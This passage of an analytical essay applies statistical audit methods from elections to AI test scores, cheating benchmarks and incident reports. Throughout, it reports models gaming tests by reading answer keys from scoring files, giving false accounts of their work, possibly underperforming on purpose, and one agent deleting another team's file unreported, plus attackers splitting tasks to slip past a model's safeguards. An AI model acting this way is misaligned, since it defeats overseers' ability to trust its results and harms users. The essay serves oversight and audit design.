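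A technical critic can accept a sample of 49 ballots but will want to see the manifest, the custody records and the order in which officials published everything. Checking more ballots will not answer objections about the paper ballots themselves. Verified Voting reports that most Texas counties use ballot-marking devices for all voters, so Appel and colleagues would have the same complaint there as in Georgia, even after a full hand count. Ordinary skeptics can therefore reject an audit because it checked too few ballots, while technical critics reject the same audit because no number of those ballots would be enough.

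Voters are the hardest group to describe because most never look at an audit. About half of those Jaffe and colleagues surveyed did not know how many states conduct audits. Independents, who have no winner to defend, seem the most open to persuasion. Committed partisans on the losing side trust elections slightly more after seeing specific findings, but their trust rises much more when their candidate wins the next election.

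Voters may also be influenced by the other audiences. Dalela and colleagues asked what would make people more confident in the size of a sample. Respondents said the most helpful things would be a method published in a freely available scientific paper, a recommendation from independent experts, and an agreement among all the parties in the election. A court decision or existing legislation would help less. The study was small, and people may not behave as they predicted. But it suggests a cheap experiment for a state that wants losers to accept a sample of 49 ballots. Both parties' chairs could sign the sampling rule in public before anyone votes.

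## Auditing an AI evaluation result

Auditing an AI test result can require as small a sample as auditing an election. To check a score on a test of 10,000 questions, auditors may need to read only 29 answers.

### A score of 80% where the bar is 70%

Suppose a hospital group will buy a medical chatbot only if more than 70% of its answers on a fixed test are acceptable. The developer reports 80% and publishes a pass or fail grade for each of the 10,000 questions. It also commits to the recorded answers before a public draw decides which ones people will read. Anyone can add up the grades and confirm that there are 8,000 passes, but the auditors still have to find out whether the grades are right.

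The auditors start by assuming that the true score, the one careful human readers would give, is 70% or lower. Then at most 7,000 of the 10,000 answers are acceptable, so at least 1,000 of the 8,000 published passes are wrong, or "overstatements". If the developer also failed some answers that deserved to pass, there must be more than 1,000 overstatements. Overstatements therefore make up at least 10% of the test.

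Each randomly drawn answer then has at least a 10% chance of being an overstatement. The chance of drawing 28 answers without finding an overstatement is at most 0.9^28, or 5.2%, and for 29 it is at most 4.7%. So if people re-grade 29 random answers and find no overstatement, they can rule out a true score of 70% or less at a 5% risk limit. They could save six draws by sampling only from the 8,000 passes, because at least one in eight of those grades would have to be wrong if the true score were 70% or less.

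As in an election, the sample size depends on the margin, which here is the distance between the published score and the bar. The last column of the table covers the case where the developer publishes only its total, so auditors have to estimate the score from scratch, as in a ballot-polling audit. The averages are for a very large test whose published score is correct.

| Published score (bar: 70%) | Answers to read if the developer publishes every grade and readers find no overstatement | Answers to read if it publishes only the total |
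|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | about 26 |
| 80% | 29 | about 120 |
| 75% | 59 | about 490 |
| 72% | 149 | about 3,100 |
| 71% | 299 | about 12,500 |

Item-by-item grades are very useful to a skeptic, and the developer can provide them with almost no extra work, since it had to grade every answer to get its total score.

10,000 grades are unlikely to all be correct, so auditors would do better with a rule that allows a few mistakes. If they expect about 2% of the grades to be overstatements, they can keep a running score that starts at 1, multiply it by 0.98/0.90 for each correct grade and by 0.02/0.10 for each overstatement, and stop when it reaches 20. This takes 36 draws instead of 29 if there are no overstatements, and each overstatement adds about 19 draws.

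### Fewer than one failure in 1,000

Now suppose the developer claims that the chatbot gives dangerous advice less than 0.1% of the time. An auditor needs a list of answers to sample from, which this claim doesn't provide. The developer can create one by committing to a million prompts and the chatbot's answer to each. The null hypothesis is then that at least 1,000 of the million answers are dangerous.

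An audit that fails at the first dangerous answer needs 2,995 safe answers in a row to pass. A developer that expects a few dangerous answers will want an audit that keeps a running score instead. Suppose the auditors guess that the true rate is 0.02%, or 200 dangerous answers in the million. A safe answer is slightly more likely if the guess is right (99.98%) than if the rate is 0.1% (99.9%), so it multiplies the score by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008. A dangerous answer is one-fifth as likely if the guess is right, so it multiplies the score by 0.2.

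At that pace, the score takes 3,743 safe answers to climb from 1 to 20. A single dangerous answer divides the score by five, and making up the loss takes about 2,011 more safe answers. An audit with one dangerous answer therefore needs about 5,750 safe answers to reach 20, and an audit with three needs about 9,800.

If the true rate is 0.02%, as the auditors guessed, the audit takes about 6,300 draws on average. At two minutes an answer, reading them takes about 210 hours, compared with 33,000 hours for the full million. A wrong guess can lengthen the audit but doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the true rate is 0.05%, the claim is still true, but the score hardly grows and the audit will probably approach a full count. If the auditors had guessed 0.05%, they would finish in about 19,500 draws.

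Publishing every grade helps less here than it did with the 80% score. If the developer reports 200 dangerous answers, its claim is false only if it missed another 800, and ruling that out still takes about 3,700 clean draws. Published records save the most work where polling is noisy, as in a close election, and polling a chatbot that almost never fails involves very little noise.

A developer whose score is 12 on the release date hasn't confirmed its claim, but because the test is anytime-valid, it can resume reading answers later and continue from 12. If the developer changes the model, the score must go back to 1, since the answers already read came from the old model.

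### Rarer failures need far more reading

The strict auditor needs more draws when the promised failure rate is lower. If failures happen at a rate r, the chance of n clean draws in a row is (1 − r)^n, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/r.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean draws needed | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
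| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 5 person-years |
| Below 1 in a million | about 3 million | 50 person-years |

The list of a million prompts is too short to test the claim in the last row. On that list, a rate below one in a million means no failures, and auditors would have to read 950,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad one. The developer would need a much longer list. Even then, if the developer allowed for some failures as described above, one dangerous answer would add about two million draws.

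A developer might propose that software read every answer and people check only the ones it flags. This works if the software misses almost no dangerous answers, but someone has to demonstrate that. Showing that fewer than one in 100,000 unflagged answers is dangerous requires checking roughly 300,000 of them, chosen at random, and finding none that are dangerous.

### Prompts that are not on the list

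Both audits concern finite claims. Each claim specifies a list, a model version, its settings and a grading rule, and people could in principle read everything on the list. The claim "the chatbot is safe" is open-ended because nobody can write down everything it covers.

A sample drawn from the list supports conclusions only about that list. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this point about testing in general. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly should do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real-world tasks don't come from that set. A developer can make its list more like real use by building it from last month's conversations, with the users' consent, though next month's users may still ask different things.

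The gap is widest when people search for failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, includes contests in which people win prizes for getting past AI models' safeguards. One contest ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. Its 4,508 entrants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at all. Those people dropped the prompts that failed and built on the ones that worked, whereas a random draw gives every prompt on a list the same chance of being chosen. The most resistant model failed in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

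Changing the instructions or tools can change the failure rate too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Their cheating rate was 33.0% under ordinary instructions and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more after warnings. An audit under any one set of instructions would have been misleading about the others. This supports Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that findings lapse when a company changes its system. Some models also behave differently when they know they are being tested, as peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tentatively found for one recent model.

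### When testers try and fail

The trouble is worse for claims that a model can't do something. Barnett and Thiergart describe tests of whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. The model passed 5% of the original tests. Another team then gave it better tools and a better procedure, and it passed 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

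Re-grading would not have caught this, because the first team's failures were real and a random sample of its transcripts would have confirmed them. A success shows that a model can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that these testers, with these tools and this much time, did not get it to succeed. Auditors can confirm this narrower claim because it describes a finite set of logged attempts.

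Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists what a developer must assume to conclude that a model can't do something dangerous because testers failed to make it do so. The developer must assume that it has thought of every route to harm, that a model would have to pass its practice tasks before it could do the dangerous thing, and that its testers have drawn out everything the model can do. The last assumption is easiest to defend for human misuse, since the testers need only be better than the attackers, and the developer can give them advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. It is very hard to defend for a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester found or deliberately do badly on the tests.

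Barnett and Thiergart want the law to require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Publishing them would help, just as checking the seals on ballot boxes helps before a count. But Barnett and Thiergart also want development to stop if the justification is inadequate, and they believe many of the assumptions can't currently be justified. Anyone who disagrees with them about how dangerous current models are will see this requirement as a moratorium, so it is unlikely to serve as a neutral standard of evidence.

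### Arguments over a grade

Every calculation so far relies on readers who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Election officials have a smaller version of this problem with ballots, because readers need only seconds to interpret a voter's mark.

Colorado's rule of counting a disputed ballot against the reported winner would also work for AI grades, but it would require larger samples. Suppose reasonable readers can't agree on 5% of the answers, all of them published as passes. If those count as overstatements, auditors would need about 180 draws to confirm the 80% score against the 70% bar, instead of a few dozen. If readers can't agree on 10%, no sample can confirm it. Disagreement is a much bigger problem for claims about rare failures. In Georgia's audit of November 2026, hand and machine readings differed in 0.02% of comparisons, which is 20 times the rate in a claim of one failure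 in 100,000. People are unlikely to judge medical advice more consistently than filled-in ovals. For such claims, a panel would have to review every answer that a reader marks as dangerous, under a rule that both sides accepted before the draw.

Independent grading matters more than careful grading. In Kouremetis's exercises, a program marked a model as successful if it produced the right secret code. Under ordinary instructions, models passed in 41.5% of runs. Kouremetis then examined every transcript and found that 37.1% of the passes came from cheating, such as looking up published solutions or reading the code from the testing software's files, which left honest successes in only 26.1% of runs. Auditors who reran the scoring program would have confirmed every pass, but reading the transcripts and counting cheating as failure would have revealed an overstatement in about 15% of runs. A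 random sample of 29 runs would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one overstated result.

Reading transcripts takes so long that testers increasingly use another AI model to do it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a model to look for cheating in its own tests. It revised this grader several times to reduce false alarms, and measured how often the grader missed cheating by running it on cases that people had found. AISI still calls its totals lower bounds, which is right because cheating that people have noticed is probably easier to detect than cheating they haven't.

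An auditor can correct for a grader's known miss rate by drawing a larger sample. If the grader catches only half of the dangerous answers, a true rate of 0.1% will look like 0.05%, and the strict auditor needs 5,990 clean draws instead of 2,995. The correction requires a trustworthy estimate of the miss rate on the kind of answer being audited.

People make mistakes too. When an AI grader flagged some of Claude Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them and at first blamed bugs in the grader, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's description of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code. Unlike a ballot, a transcript can contain a persuasive but false explanation, so a reader has to check what the model did as well as what it wrote.

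Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human readers and AI judges can both be unreliable, and avoids much of the problem by planting a loophole in each task. An agent that uses the loophole leaves a trace, which a program can detect without interpreting anything. Efroni has also released every transcript so that critics can re-read them. The method detects only the use of planted loopholes, so a human or AI judge would still have to read the transcripts to find other kinds of cheating.

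### Gray Swan's cheating scores

Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models. Its most quoted result is how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A skeptic might call that carelessness rather than cheating, and would want to read the record of the run.

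The population is those 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's researchers wrote them, so they aren't a random sample of the work people give to agents, and a score of 0.8% doesn't mean Astra will cheat on one job in 125. Running a scenario five times gives a more precise estimate for that scenario but no information about other scenarios.

Each score also rests on few runs. Five runs of each scenario make 125, so a score of 0.8% would be one cheat. (Some other scores, such as 4.1%, don't match a whole number out of 125, so not every scenario can have had exactly five runs.) One cheat in 125 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, scored 4.1%, with a published interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. A skeptic should therefore believe the gap between Astra and Flash but be wary of the order among the best models.

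Gray Swan publishes its data for free, by model and environment, so anyone can recompute the averages. But it keeps the test items private to stop developers from training on them. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the scenarios or decide for themselves whether a particular run involved cheating. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it ranks its potential customers. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings solid enough to cite in their own safety documents. The results contain no obvious sign of favoritism. For example, Gray Swan is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, but an Nvidia model was the easiest to break in its November contest.

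A small audit could settle much of the remaining doubt without making the test public. Gray Swan would publish a fingerprint of every transcript, and two readers, one chosen by each side, would read a random sample in confidence. Suppose a critic says that Flash didn't really cheat more than Astra in the recorded runs. The published gap is 62 points, so the critic can be right only if Gray Swan misgraded at least 31% of the runs of one of the two models. If it did, the chance that the readers would agree with all the grades in a random sample of nine runs from each model is under 4%. A sample wouldn't be enough to check the gap between Astra and Opus 5.5, which is only 3.3 points. That would take 181 runs of each model, and only about 125 exist, so the readers would have to read them all, which would take a few days.

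### Epoch AI on Claude Mythos

In the Mythos dispute, by contrast, critics suspect a developer of exaggerating a danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence.

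Epoch combined scores from about fifteen tests of exploiting flaws into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview. A published fingerprint of the tested version would have prevented that confusion.

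The population consists of tests that happened to have public scores for enough models. Most of them measure whether a model can exploit known flaws. Skeptics can recheck some of the scores much more thoroughly than others.

| Test | Where Epoch got the scores | What a skeptic can recheck |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 flaws in a browser component) | Full recorded runs, but only a website's figures for the released Mythos Preview | The runs of the other models |
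| CyberGym (1,507 past flaws) | A public leaderboard and company documents | The arithmetic |
| AISI's hacking challenges | Mostly values read off AISI's charts | That the charts match |
| OpenAI's private simulated networks | OpenAI's own documents | That the documents match |
| XBOW, a security company's private test | A chart, with no further details confirmed | That the chart matches |

A reader can draw up such a table because Epoch is open about all of this. Epoch also makes its own adjustments. For example, it estimates that only about 65% of the flaws in a test called ExploitGym can be fully exploited, rescales the scores to match, and reports that any figure of 50% or more gives similar results. This is good practice and addresses doubts about Epoch's choices, but it can't address doubts about a transcript that nobody outside has read. On ExploitBench, the missing runs belong to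 the model in dispute. Someone who suspects hype should give more weight to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, since AISI ran its own tests and has no product to sell. AISI found continued improvement on single challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's program offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the rise probably reflects increased searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that several AI scanners had already examined. According to AISLE, a startup, a number of the flaws that Anthropic publicized can also be spotted by small models that anyone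 can download.

Epoch concludes that the size of the practical advance in finding flaws is unclear, which seems right. The word "leap" implies both that Mythos Preview can find certain flaws and that earlier models couldn't have found them. A confirmed flaw is good evidence for the first claim. The second rests on the kind of failed attempt that misled the first testers of GPT-4 Turbo. AISLE's claim and the curl result both bear on this second claim.

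An audit could test a narrower version of the claim. The organizers would fix a long public list of software libraries, draw from it at random, and give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget for each library. The maintainers would confirm or reject each reported flaw. Each library would then count as a ballot in a two-candidate race, with a vote for the model that found more real flaws or a blank if they tied. If Mythos Preview won 60% of the libraries that weren't ties, about 150 such libraries would be enough to confirm its lead at a 5% risk limit. The result would hold only for that list and that budget. The main burden would probably fall on the maintainers, whose time is also taken up by a flood of reported flaws.

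## Auditing claims about AI incidents

An AI developer can design a test so that outsiders can check the result, but anyone who makes a claim about an incident has to rely on whatever records the developer, the victims and the users happened to keep.

People also make quite different claims about incidents, and a random sample tests some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Example | What a random sample can test |
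|---|---|---|
| An incident happened as described | Hackers used an AI model to break into several companies | Details that are proportions, such as how much of the work the model did |
| Incidents of a kind are rare | Fewer than 1,000 of 10 million conversations gave serious help with a crime | The whole claim, if the log is complete |
| The developer reported every incident it knew of | A company says it told the government about all of them | Whether entries on some other list are missing from the reports |

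### Claude and the hackers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says it detected the attack in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked innocent individually. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

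Security researchers quickly complained that they couldn't check this. Some called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or malicious files that defenders can look for in their own systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also objected to the missing indicators. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to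 step in, and where the model had made things up.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. Anthropic also says it notified the authorities and affected organizations. It may have had good reasons not to publish more, since indicators can show hackers how they were caught and attack details can identify a victim.

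Anthropic's account also includes facts that make the story less dramatic. Claude often overstated what it had found, and sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that turned out not to work. Klein said that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. A company that wanted only to make its product look frightening would probably have left these facts out. Including them is some evidence of good faith, but it doesn't let anyone else check the rest of the account.

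Anthropic has since become more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, lists indicators for several hacking groups. This answers Beaumont's complaint better than Easterly's. A defender who finds one of the hackers' addresses in its records learns that the hackers were there, but not whether Claude or a person chose the commands.

### What Anthropic could show, and to whom

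Different parts of the story need different evidence, and not all of it has to be public.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The break-ins happened | Indicators, and confirmation from victims | Defenders could see the indicators, and a few reviewers the victims' names |
| Claude did most of the work | Transcripts with times | Readers whom the doubters choose, in confidence |
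| The hackers worked for China | Links to earlier attacks, and intelligence reports | Reviewers with security clearance |
| Nobody edited the case file later | A fingerprint of the file | Everyone |

The 80 to 90% figure is a proportion, so readers could check it by sampling. Suppose the case file lists several thousand actions and a critic thinks people carried out at least half of them. If Claude's true share was 85%, readers would need to check only about a dozen randomly chosen actions, on average, to reject the critic's view at a 5% risk limit. Confirming that the share was above 80% would take about 360.

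Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an action. The list would also leave out the work of building the software that directed Claude, because people did that before the attacks began. So the figure could be accurate but misleading about how much the hackers depended on AI.

A determined skeptic who suspects that Anthropic invented the transcripts could check them against the victims' server logs, which Anthropic doesn't control. The skeptic could draw 59 commands at random from the transcripts and ask the victims whether their logs show the same command at the same time. If all 59 matched, the skeptic could rule out, at a 5% risk limit, that at least one command in 20 was fabricated. Some victims won't have kept good logs, and each command that they can't confirm would count against Anthropic.

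Sampling can't help with the claim about China. Klein pointed to targets that suited Chinese intelligence, overlaps with earlier hacking campaigns, and activity that mostly ran from nine to six with no work on weekends, and said he couldn't reveal everything. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a major American model when it could have used a private one, and suggested that the hackers wanted people to notice. Neither argument is conclusive. An assessment by a second organization with its own intelligence would help more than any number of transcripts.

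The parties need to write down the exact claim before they check it. CyberScoop reported that, according to Anthropic, hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations. Anthropic had said that the hackers targeted about 30 and got into a handful. An audit of the news story would refute a claim the company never made.

### Rare incidents in 10 million conversations

Random sampling is better suited to checking a claim that incidents are rare, because such a claim describes a whole log. Suppose a developer says that fewer than 1,000 of its 10 million logged conversations were serious incidents, defined as conversations in which the model gave substantial help with a crime. The definition has to depend on the conversation's content, since a log seldom shows what the user did afterward.

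The auditors assume that the log holds at least 1,000 incidents, or one in every 10,000 conversations. As with the chatbot's dangerous answers, they can reject that assumption at a 5% risk limit if they draw enough random conversations in a row that are all harmless. Here they need 29,956, which would take about 1,000 hours to read.

That plan works only if incidents are much rarer than the claim requires. If there were 400 incidents, the claim would be true, but a sample of 29,956 conversations would contain no incidents only about 30% of the time. Auditors who expected 400 could instead use a running score that tolerates some incidents, which would require about 128,000 conversations on average.

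### Looking harder where the alarms go off

Developers already run software that scans conversations for signs of misuse, and auditors can use its flags to save work. Suppose the software flags 10,000 of the 10 million conversations. People read all the flagged conversations and find 400 incidents.

The claim of fewer than 1,000 incidents is now false only if the other 9,990,000 conversations contain at least 600 more. Auditors can rule that out if 49,878 random draws from those unflagged conversations contain no incidents. Including the flagged conversations, they would review about 60,000, less than half of the 128,000 in the plain audit. The audit shrinks this much only if the software misses very few incidents. If it missed 20, the unflagged sample would still have about a 90% chance of containing none of them.

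Auditors can't skip the unflagged conversations, because nobody knows beforehand how much the software misses. If it caught 400 serious incidents but catches only one in four, there were 1,600 in total, and the claim is false. In that case, only about one audit in 400 would find no incidents in a random sample of 49,878 unflagged conversations. Sampling also removes any advantage from making the software less sensitive, because the incidents it stopped flagging would still be among the conversations that auditors sample from.

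Readers can fail too. Each task in the espionage campaign looked legitimate in isolation, so a reader who drew one of those conversations at random might have marked it harmless. Auditors could instead draw accounts at random and read everything that each account did. If 500,000 accounts had 20 conversations each, auditors would have to read about 29,000 accounts, or some 580,000 conversations, and find no such attacks to show that fewer than 50 accounts were running them. That would take around ten person-years of reading, and auditors might still miss an attack if the hackers spread their work over several accounts.

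### A single catastrophe

An election audit can treat all ballots alike because each counts for one vote, but AI incidents differ enormously in how much harm they do. A log with 900 cases of help with petty fraud and one of help with a biological weapon would satisfy a claim of fewer than 1,000 incidents.

The audit would almost certainly miss the weapon, because a sample of 29,956 conversations has a 0.3% chance of including any particular one. To have a 95% chance of finding it, auditors would have to read 9.5 million conversations, which would take nearly 160 person-years.

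The sample is more likely to include part of a disaster that involved many conversations. If an attack took up 500 of the 10 million, the sample would include at least one of them 78% of the time, although the reader would still have to recognize it. For the worst events, developers have to rely on alarms, tips and investigations, and a clean sample does not justify spending less on them.

### Reading other people's conversations

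Most of the users whose conversations auditors draw have done nothing wrong, and some will have written about their health, marriages or employers. Auditors would read only one conversation in 334, but a user with 200 conversations in the log would have about a 45% chance that someone read at least one. Checking a stronger safety claim would reduce users' privacy further. If the developer claimed fewer than 100 incidents instead of 1,000, the audit would need roughly 300,000 conversations, and nearly every user with 200 conversations in the log would have at least one read.

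People who misuse a model have the most reason to refuse consent. If the users who refuse account for 10% of the conversations, a million conversations count as possible incidents under the rule for missing records, and the developer can't confirm its claim.

It seems better to include everyone and limit what readers can do. Software could remove names before people read anything. The readers could work on the log holder's premises, keep no copies and record only a grade for each conversation. Removing names may hide that a threat concerns a real person, so readers would need a way to ask for the original. The rules should also cover what a reader does on finding someone who plans to hurt somebody.

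### Incidents missing from the list

A log can show how often something happened, but not whether the developer reported it. To test the claim that the developer reported every incident it knew of, auditors need an incident list that the developer didn't write.

Outside lists of AI incidents come from users' complaints, lawsuits, news reports and public databases. Auditors could draw 59 entries at random from a combined list and look for each in the developer's reports. If all 59 were there, they could conclude, at a 5% risk limit, that less than 5% of the list was missing from the reports. This check covers only incidents that somebody outside the developer noticed. Court filings contain allegations, so someone would have to decide which ones described real incidents.

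Auditors could also start from the developer's internal records. The company would commit to a list of every account it had banned and every safety investigation it had opened, and readers would check a random selection against the reports. This would catch incidents that the company knew about and kept quiet, but not those it had avoided investigating.

The overlap between two lists of incidents gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose the developer reports 40 incidents, outsiders list 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer reported 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If it also reported 40% of all incidents, the total is 40/0.4, or 100. The two lists together contain 58 incidents, so about 42 are on neither.

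With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130. The method also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of appearing on the other. That is hard to believe, because dramatic incidents are more likely to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, has an entry for the espionage campaign, but Anthropic itself made the campaign public, so the entry doesn't help show whether Anthropic reports everything.

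A developer could exploit this weakness by reporting only what the press has already found. If it reported only the 12 incidents that are also on the outsiders' list, the estimated total would be 30 and the estimated number on neither list would be zero. A high estimate is therefore a useful warning, but a low one shouldn't reassure anyone.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

Governments have begun to require reports of incidents, and the rules differ a good deal.

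| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, on high-risk systems | Serious incidents | At most 15 days | National authorities where the incident happened |
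| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or for imminent danger a suitable authority such as the police |

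The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's shortest reporting deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It then requires an update at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

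Article 73's reporting duty covers AI in sensitive uses, and its start date is unclear. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* lists the duty as having applied to some AI in regulated products since August 2026.

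California and New York use the same definition. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 8828* count four things as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.
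3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and will instead publish a yearly summary of anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. This protects trade secrets and security, but nobody outside the government can compare an anonymized total with a list of lawsuits.

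### Does anyone check that the reports are complete?

None of these rules requires an outsider to check a company's claims about incidents. The EU code comes closest. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign it agree to monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and others a way to report incidents. These are the right sources to compare a company's claims against, but the company does the comparison itself, so it gives a skeptic no independent evidence.

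California fines large developers up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and New York will fine them up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can owe these fines, so a first fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. The state also has to find out about the incident, which it might do through an employee. California forbids developers to punish staff who work on safety incidents if they tell the authorities that the company has broken the law. This protection is probably the best check in any of the rules on whether companies report every incident, although employees can reveal only what they know.

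The public can also report incidents, through an online portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state therefore has the two lists that an overlap estimate needs, one from developers and one from everyone else. However, the law requires officials to review the developers' reports but only permits them to review the public's. California could start testing whether the lists are complete by matching them each year and publishing the overlap.

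New York could go further by regulation. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's regulator has broad power to write rules under the act, while California's does not. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373* (2026) would address outside verification of developers' compliance, but it was still in committee in the summer. Federal efforts to override state AI laws could block both the rules and the bill.

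### What counts as an incident

A completeness check can only find unreported incidents that fit the definition it uses. Claude's part in the espionage campaign would probably not have been a critical safety incident under the California and New York definition, because Anthropic reported no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, and people approved the main steps. A developer could therefore comply with either law without mentioning a campaign like that one.

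The EU code is broader. It covers serious harm to one person's mental or physical health when a company establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm. Suppose a teenager is hospitalized after weeks of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm. The code would probably require the company to report this if it accepted that the chatbot was partly to blame, but the company makes that judgment itself and may expect a lawsuit. The code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to file one.

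The American clause about deception will cause arguments as well. A critic could say that Gemini 4 Argon was trying to get around Google's controls when it gamed its grading in training, and Google could reasonably reply that this didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under these laws, the developer decides whether the clause applies before anyone else hears of the case.

Auditors can't remove such disagreements, but they can show when the result depends on them. Each side would write its definition before the draw, and the readers would grade every sampled case under both. If a developer's claim of fewer than 1,000 incidents held under its own definition but failed under its critics', the auditors would publish both findings. They could also record near misses, which the EU code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses should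 be more common than serious incidents, so a sample of ordinary size is more likely to include some.
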